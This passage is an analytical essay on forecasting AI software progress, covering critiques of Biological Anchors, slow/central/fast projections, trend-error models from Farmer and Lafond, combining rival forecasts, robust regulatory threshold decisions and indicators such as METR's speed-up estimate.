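Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Biological Anchors two years after it appeared. He thought it overconfident because it used single fixed values for central inputs, including software progress, instead of distributions that could change over time. Alexander agrees, and adds that a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown how much the forecast depended on software progress. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, had noticed this informally. He pointed out that a model with many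 parts may depend on only one or two, and complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong parts.

The simplified calculation supports this. At 3.6× a year, a requirement ten times higher delays the date by less than two years. The error in the growth rates moved the date by ten years, and the requirement would have to change by a factor of about 300,000 to have the same effect. Errors in a yearly rate also compound, so using 1.3× instead of 3× produces a difference of over 4,000× after ten years. Most of the argument was about the anchors, but a few more weeks spent on software progress would probably have improved the forecast more.

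Distributions alone wouldn't have been enough, since Davidson used them and his median was still late. A range built from the two studies Cotra consulted would have run from about 1.3× to 1.9× a year, leaving out 3×. A sensitivity analysis limited to that range would have left it out too. The spread of published estimates is a poor guide to uncertainty when there are few studies and none measures the quantity being forecast.

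More studies have not removed the uncertainty. The 80% interval for software progress in the essay from Epoch AI's newsletter runs from 2× to 50× a year, with 10× in the middle. If compute grows 3.6× a year, the 10^12-fold increase takes about 14 years at the low end of that interval, 8 years in the middle and 5 years at the high end.

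## How should slow, central and fast projections be made?

Slow, central and fast are clearer labels for these projections than worst, expected and best, because people disagree about whether fast progress is good news. A small company that wants to train its own model gains when the compute requirement falls. A regulator whose rules start at a certain amount of training compute has a harder job, since more developers can build powerful models below the limit. A firm that has just paid for a huge data centre could gain or lose, because its chips can do more but its rivals need fewer of them. The slow, central and fast cases can stand for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a given date.

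Forecasts of dates reverse the percentiles, so the fast case is a low percentile. In an interactive model of transformative AI that Epoch AI published in 2023, the 10th percentile was 2025, the median 2029 and the 90th percentile 2084. That 2025 passed without transformative AI hardly counts against the model, because the model implied a 90% chance of this.

A projection should also state its conditions. Until January 2024, Epoch AI's graphs showed when transformative AI would arrive if it arrived this century, which made early dates look more likely than the model implied. In 2026, the AI Futures Project's documents implied that its forecasts allowed for political slowdowns, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. It now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible.

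### Percentiles, bounds and narratives

If forecasters are well calibrated, the truth falls outside their 80% intervals one time in five. Outcomes as extreme as the slow and fast cases are therefore fairly common, and a planner who worries about extremes needs to consider even slower and faster progress.

Percentiles also apply to one quantity at a time, so combining fast assumptions about chips, spending, data and algorithms gives a projection much less likely than a fast case. Suppose software progress over a year is 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, while training compute grows 4×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 8×. Multiplying the two fast figures, 50× and 8×, gives 400×. If the two quantities vary independently, the 90th percentile of their product is only about 230×, and the chance of exceeding 400× is about 5%. With four independent and equally uncertain inputs, the chance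 of exceeding the product of all four fast figures is about 1 in 200.

A bound is a value that a quantity is unlikely to go beyond. Epoch AI's interactive model starts from a "soft upper bound" on the compute that transformative AI would need. The bound assumes that developers train large models to imitate human reasoning, but they might find a method that needs less compute. To turn the bound into a forecast, Epoch AI shrinks each simulated requirement towards 10^25 FLOP, keeping five-sevenths of the distance on a log scale, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30. Without some adjustment like this, a central projection based on an upper bound would be too late.

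A narrative scenario shouldn't serve as the 50th percentile, because it can be unlikely even if every part of it is the best guess. Ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only about an 11% chance of all being right. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is useful to work through specific hypotheses even if any particular one is unlikely.

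*AI 2027* can still be used to measure the pace of progress. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the pace in the scenario. At 75%, full automation of coding would come in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This comparison only works if events follow the same general course as the scenario.

Scenarios are also useful when futures differ in kind as well as speed. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points to the climate panel's Shared Socio-economic Pathways, which combine stories about the world with modelled social and economic baselines. For learning methods, Price, Alkire and Ahmadi (2025), in *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, describe three futures:

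- Data runs short, larger models stop paying off, and small, focused systems dominate.
- Synthetic data is plentiful, but new algorithms can't get much out of it. Work on large models continues, though small ones probably dominate.
- Data is plentiful and algorithms use it more efficiently, so ever-larger models remain important.

A single rate of software progress could hide these differences. In the data-limited future, small models might become much cheaper to train while the most capable models barely improved.

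### Trends with tested errors

The simplest projection extends a trend, but the error around the line is easy to understate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived the error from a simple model and then tested it on past technologies. Their model is a random walk with drift. If y_t is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, then

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

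The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. A forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The average squared error, measured in units of K², is then

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The term τ comes from the shocks. Each one shifts the level permanently, so the shocks accumulate. Because they partly cancel, the square of their total grows only in proportion to the number of years. An error in the estimated trend is repeated every year, so it doesn't cancel. It produces the τ²/m term, which grows with the square of the horizon and shrinks with a longer record. The fraction in front allows for the difficulty of estimating K from little data.

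With ten yearly changes to learn from, the formula gives:

| Years ahead | From shocks (τ) | From misjudging the trend (τ²/m) | Typical error, in units of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 8.8 |

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that, not knowing the trend causes more of the error.

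Farmer and Lafond tested this by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. They made over 6,000 such forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies ranging from transistors to beer. Errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because good years tend to follow good years. Adding this tendency to the model gave a close fit. Errors also fell when the forecasts used longer records, at least up to 16 years.

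Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies would be dropped, so the test probably makes trends look somewhat more dependable than they are.

Software progress doesn't have a consistent yearly series like the price of solar panels, so K can't be measured directly. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also noisier, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly change in log cost. For a trend of 3× a year, this gives a K of about 0.86. With ten years of data and the correction for runs of good years, a three-year forecast has a median of 27× and an 80% interval from about 1.8× to 410×. This goes slightly beyond the range of their data, in which the fastest technology, DNA sequencing, improved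 by 2.3× a year. The forecast also assumes that the past trend is accurately measured, which it isn't.

Forecasters could also predict progress from effort instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) applies the same kind of test to curves that relate a technology's cost to its cumulative production, but it assumes that forecasters already know future production. Forecasting software progress from cumulative research effort and r, the returns to research, would also require a forecast of research effort, and AI agents make that unusually hard.

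### Three years at 10× a year

Epoch AI's newsletter gives a guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, which we can use as a worked example. The interval is symmetrical on a log scale, since 2× and 50× are both a factor of five from 10×. We can therefore use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. The median after three years is 10³, or 1,000×, but the width of the distribution depends on what the interval means.

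The yearly rate may be constant but poorly measured. In that case, a rate of 2× gives 8× over three years, and a rate of 50× gives 125,000×. Or each year's rate may be an independent draw from the distribution. Good and bad years then partly cancel, so over three years the standard deviation of the logarithm grows by a factor of √3 rather than 3. The range then extends by a factor of 5^√3, or about 16, on each side of the median.

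| What the yearly interval means | Slow | Central | Fast | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed but unknown rate | 8× | 1,000× | 125,000× | 1.2 million× |
| Half the variance persists, half is new each year | 19× | 1,000× | 51,500× | 113,000× |
| A new draw every year | 62× | 1,000× | 16,200× | 10,700× |

The two rows correspond to the two terms in Farmer and Lafond's formula. The top row shows the effect of misjudging the trend, and the bottom row shows the effect of accumulating shocks. The newsletter's interval mostly reflects poor measurement of a single rate, so the top row is the closer match. Treating each year as a separate draw would make the fast case nearly eight times too small.

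This doesn't mean the rate will last for three years. After a 125,000× gain, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 8 × 10^20, which a single H100 at full speed could do in about nine days. That is hard to believe of any ordinary improvement. It is also hard to believe that the rate held in the past. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency between them, which the newsletter's writer says "seems crazy" for two designs that aren't very different. If better data and larger training runs account for much of the gain, as he thinks, the rate depends on inputs that may not keep growing.

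The means in the table show why "expected progress" needs a definition. With a fixed but unknown rate, the mean is 1.2 million×, well above the fast case, and there is only about a 3% chance of progress that large. A few enormous outcomes determine almost the whole average. If we average the compute requirement instead of the efficiency gain, the mean requirement after three years is about 1.2 times today's, because the distribution includes a small chance that methods get much worse, even though developers could keep using the old ones.

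So the same forecast gives a million-fold improvement or a slight deterioration, depending on which quantity one averages. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median for a related reason. When the trend is uncertain, the mean cost grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. The median doesn't have this problem, and for a lognormal distribution it is also the average on a log scale.

Epoch AI's interactive model limits the problem by putting a ceiling on efficiency gains, with a median of about 160,000× relative to 2023 and an 80% interval from roughly 180× to a trillion×. Cutting off the worked example at 160,000× lowers the mean from 1.2 million× to about 24,000× but leaves all three percentiles unchanged. The mean therefore depends mostly on the ceiling, which nobody has observed.

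### Adding a possible simplification

A new and much simpler method would be an event, which a smooth trend describes badly, so it is better to forecast the trend and the event separately and combine them in a mixture. Steven Byrnes's rough figure for improvements to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer is 1.3× a year, which comes to 2.2× over three years. If we assume a 30% chance of a new method that brings a further 60× gain, the mixture has a 70% chance of 2.2× and a 30% chance of about 132×.

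The median is still 2.2×, since that happens 70% of the time, but the 90th percentile is 132×. The mean is 41×, a result that can't happen in this simple version, where the only outcomes are 2.2× and 132×. Small changes in the chance of a jump can also have a strange effect on the three cases:

| Chance of a 60× jump | Slow | Central | Fast | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 2.2× | 2.2× | 2.2× | 14× |
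| 30% | 2.2× | 2.2× | 132× | 41× |
| 55% | 2.2× | 132× | 132× | 73× |

If the jump has a 9% probability, it disappears from the projection, even though that chance of a 60× gain could easily matter more to a planner than anything else in it. At 11%, the jump would become the whole fast case. Including uncertainty about the trend and the jump would make this change less abrupt but wouldn't remove it, so a forecaster should publish the jump's probability and size next to the percentiles.

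The 30% comes from applying the counting formula to one large change in 11 years and projecting three years ahead. It is probably too high for this purpose, because the formula covers large changes of any kind, and a 60× jump within three years would require developers to find the method, scale it up and adopt it in that time.

Adding a jump to a trend that already includes past jumps counts jumps twice. The calculation above avoids this because Byrnes's 1.3× leaves out the Transformer. The familiar figure of about 3× a year for language models includes the Transformer, and implies a gain of 22,000× over nine years. If a single jump supplied 60× of that gain, the remaining 370× is equivalent to only 1.9× a year, or about 7× in three years. A three-year projection with another 60× jump would then be about 430×, whereas applying the jump to the full trend would give about 1,700×.

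If jumps keep occurring as often as before, separating them from the trend leaves average progress on a log scale unchanged, but it changes the slow, central and fast projections. Most three-year periods would bring roughly a 7× improvement instead of 28×, and a minority would bring far more. Error bars can also count jumps twice, because Farmer and Lafond's data include some breaks in trend, so errors calibrated on those data already make some allowance for surprises.

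The AI Futures Project found a related mistake in its own model. It had assumed that the current pace of progress was what human researchers would achieve alone, although AI systems were already speeding up their work. Adding the effect of automation to that pace counted some of the speed-up twice, so the model projected progress that was too fast. Anyone who extends the 2026 trend and then multiplies it by a speed-up from AI agents risks the same double counting.

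### Combining rival models

Forecasters often have several models and no agreement about which one is right. For its review of AI forecasts, Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each model's assumptions were to be essentially accurate. If each model's weight represents that likelihood, the natural way to combine the models' probabilities is a weighted average, which Epoch AI used. For forecasts made by people, it used the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p).

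The two methods differ most when the models disagree. If one model gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 50%, the plain average with equal weights is about 26%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. A single model that puts the chance at zero makes the geometric result zero, even if that model has little weight. Epoch AI found that its combined forecasts depended even more on how it combined the models than on the weights.

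We can combine two forecasts of software progress for the coming year in a mixture that gives each equal weight. One is 2.7×, with the fairly narrow interval of the 2024 language-model study. The other is MIRI's guess of 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. If we treat both as lognormal, the slow, central and fast cases are about 1.8×, 3.7× and 91×. The median stays near 2.7× because the narrow forecast puts so much probability there, and the fast case comes entirely from the wide one. Averaging the two rates on a log scale would give 7.3×, which describes neither forecast well. However, the narrow forecast should have this much influence only if its interval reflects the main sources of error, and the study's interval covers little beyond statistical noise.

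Published models also need an assumption about how far evidence from one field applies to another. Epoch AI's interactive model started with the rate for image classifiers, about 2.5× a year, because Epoch had data for it. The model then multiplied the yearly growth, measured in powers of ten, by a "domain transfer multiplier". Epoch polled its own staff for the multiplier's value and got a median of about two-thirds, with an 80% interval from 0.36 to 1.24. At the median, 2.5× a year becomes 1.8×.

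Making this step explicit was sensible because it let readers see the assumption and change it. But a multiplier based on a poll is only as reliable as the opinions polled. The underlying rate was also hard to pick. In 2023 alone, according to the log of revisions, the 80% interval went from 2.2–5.6× a year to 1.6–4.5×, and then to 1.8–6×. All three intervals exclude the 10× that Epoch AI's newsletter later gave as a central estimate, though that figure also covers data and post-training.

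The AI Futures model handles research differently, by including the feedback from AI systems to further progress. To forecast when AI will fully automate coding, its builders combined three methods in August 2026, based on time horizons, company revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. They trusted the speed-up method most. Its simplest version has only three inputs:

months remaining = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

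Here u is today's speed-up, U is the speed-up at which full automation arrives, and D is the number of months u − 1 takes to double. One is subtracted because a speed-up of 1× means no help. Daniel Kokotajlo's medians were u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5, which put full automation 21 months away, in spring 2028.

A forecaster can change one input at a time to see which deserves more research:

| Change | Months remaining |
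|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| U is 32 instead of 20 | 25 |
| D is 3.5 instead of 5 | 15 |
| u is 1.04 instead of 2 | 44 |

The exact threshold for full automation hardly affects this forecast, but today's speed-up affects it a great deal if it is close to 1×. Kokotajlo treated 1.04× as something like a lower bound. Better measurements of how much AI helps programmers now would therefore improve the forecast more than a long debate about what counts as full automation.

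All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. It is a weak reason, because the methods share the rest of the model and the same few people chose all the inputs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but one had already seen the output of the simplified speed-up model. They acknowledged that they might have been biased towards confirming their existing views.

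### Allowing for what no model lists

Every distribution leaves out possibilities that its builder didn't think of. Forecasters often respond by moving some probability away from the model's answer. In the August update, Brendan Halstead's version of the AI Futures model gave a 70% chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. Eli Lifland had similarly moved an earlier model's median from December 2028 to 2030 to allow for unknown problems, and by August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

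Both adjustments moved probability towards later dates. This is reasonable if most unknown problems are obstacles, but it lowers the chance of an early surprise, even though the forecaster may have meant to widen the range. Three months later, all of the project's forecasters moved their estimates towards 2027 in response to new evidence. Halstead adjusted the length of the next stage, from automated coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, in both directions. In some simulations he set a minimum of six months, in case of unknown bottlenecks, and in many he set a maximum of two, five or ten years, because the model left out faster chip production.

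The shape of the tails can matter as well as their width. Farmer and Lafond used a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than the bell curve, because a forecaster who estimates volatility from a few years of data may badly underestimate it. If the yearly 80% interval is again 2× to 50×, a one-in-a-hundred year reaches about 190× with a lognormal distribution and about 510× with a t distribution suited to five years of data. Both distributions give the same slow, central and fast cases, so those cases wouldn't show the difference.

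Even a fat-tailed distribution may not cover a change in how research works. The lognormal distribution built from the newsletter's interval gives a 100,000× gain in one year a chance of less than one in a trillion, yet the writer puts the chance at about 15% if AI research becomes automated. These estimates are compatible because the interval describes only the present rate of progress. A three-year projection has to include both the present rate and the possibility of automation. If full automation had a 20% chance of arriving in time, that alone would imply about a 3% chance of such a gain.

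A stress test asks what would follow from an assumption that the forecaster doubts but can't exclude. It needs no probability. Over three years, some useful tests for software progress are:

- The most severe correction for selection bias is right, and the true rate is 1.13× a year. The gain is 1.4×.
- Larger training runs and better data stop helping, and only the core algorithm improves, at 1.3× a year. The gain is 2.2×.
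- Algorithms improve at the 2.23× a year that one can derive from the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues at 10^23 FLOP, and nothing else contributes. The gain is 11×.
- Automated research produces the five orders of magnitude. The gain is at least 100,000×.

Two of these gains are below the slow case of 8×, although some serious evidence supports each. That suggests the lower end of the newsletter's interval is too high for algorithms alone, or that better data accounts for much of the total.

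### Decisions that hold up across cases

People who can't agree on probabilities may still agree on what to do. Robust decision making starts from the available plans instead of a best forecast. An analyst tests each plan under many combinations of assumptions, looks for the conditions in which it fails, and tries to change it so that it fails less often or less badly. The aim is a plan that does acceptably well in all plausible cases, even if another plan would be better in the most likely one.

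Suppose a regulator wants its rules to cover any model as capable as those that take 10^26 FLOP today. In three years, the same capability would need about 10^25 FLOP in the slow case, 10^23 in the central case and 10^21 in the fast case. The regulator would miss dangerous models if it set the threshold too high and burden thousands of harmless projects if it set it too low. The table uses invented penalties to show how much worse each plan does in each case than the best plan for that case.

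| Plan | Slow | Central | Fast | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^25 FLOP | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Threshold of 10^23 FLOP | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Threshold of 10^21 FLOP | 9 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Test capabilities and revise the threshold every year | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Yearly revision is not the best plan in any of the three cases, because testing costs money and the threshold always lags a little, but its worst-case loss is the smallest of any plan. If the regulator gave the central case a 50% chance and the others 25% each, the average loss would be 2.25 for yearly revision and 2.0 for a fixed threshold of 10^23. Yearly revision therefore has a slightly higher average loss but protects the regulator if its estimate of the rate is badly wrong.

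This approach still requires judgement about which cases to include. An analyst who adds an absurdly fast case can make almost any cheap plan look reckless, and one who leaves out the slow cases can justify expensive precautions that achieve little. People also still have to consider probabilities when they decide which futures are plausible enough to test. The method is most useful when a plan can change as evidence arrives, and least useful for large, irreversible commitments, such as building a power station for one data centre.

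### What would move a forecaster between cases?

Any plan that changes with the evidence needs indicators, and the forecaster should know roughly how far each one would shift the projection. Suppose a careful new study estimates software progress at 3× a year, with an 80% interval from 1× to 9×, and its errors are independent of the earlier evidence. Combining it with the guess of 10× (2× to 50×), with more weight on the narrower estimate, gives 4.4× a year, with an interval from 1.8× to 11×. If the rate then stays fixed, the central three-year projection falls from 1,000× to about 85×. The slow case becomes 6×, and the fast case falls by a factor of nearly 100, to 1,300×.

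Price and colleagues identify two developments to watch: ways to generate synthetic data that bring broad improvements, and architectures that learn more from the same data. The table adds others.

| What to watch | Points towards slow | Points towards fast |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new training recipes, compared each year at the same compute | New recipes save little | New recipes save several-fold, at large budgets too |
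| The largest training runs stop growing | Measured software progress slows with them | It continues at nearly the same rate |
| Synthetic data | It helps only with tasks like those it contains | It improves many unrelated abilities |
| AI systems in research | They produce more code, but efficiency improves no faster | Efficiency improves faster for the same human effort |

The best indicators distinguish between explanations that fit the past equally well. A slowdown in compute growth, for example, would help show whether recent gains came from new ideas or from using the Transformer at ever larger scales. A higher benchmark score would be much less informative, because better methods, more compute and practice on similar problems could all produce it.

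Forecasters should also decide in advance what would count as a forecast being right or wrong. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits forecasts made in mid-January of that year. By early March, the forecast about the length of software tasks already looked clearly too conservative. A prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal later seemed to have failed too, but the result was more ambiguous on closer inspection. A numerical forecast with a named test is easier to judge, though it may measure something less important.

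The size of an update should depend on how accurate the evidence is. For example, the November 2026 forecasts drew on METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which put the pace from AI alone at about 1.7 times normal. Before this, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Afterwards, they all forecast that it would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

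However, METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3× to 3×. Applying the same 80% share on a log scale puts AI's contribution between about 1.2× and 2.4×. The low end would be a modest speed-up that fits a central case, and the high end would be strong evidence for a fast one. A forecaster who accepted METR's estimate should therefore have moved some probability from the central case to the fast case, but left a substantial share in the central case. Data from a second company, or a direct measurement of how quickly training efficiency is improving, would justify a larger move.
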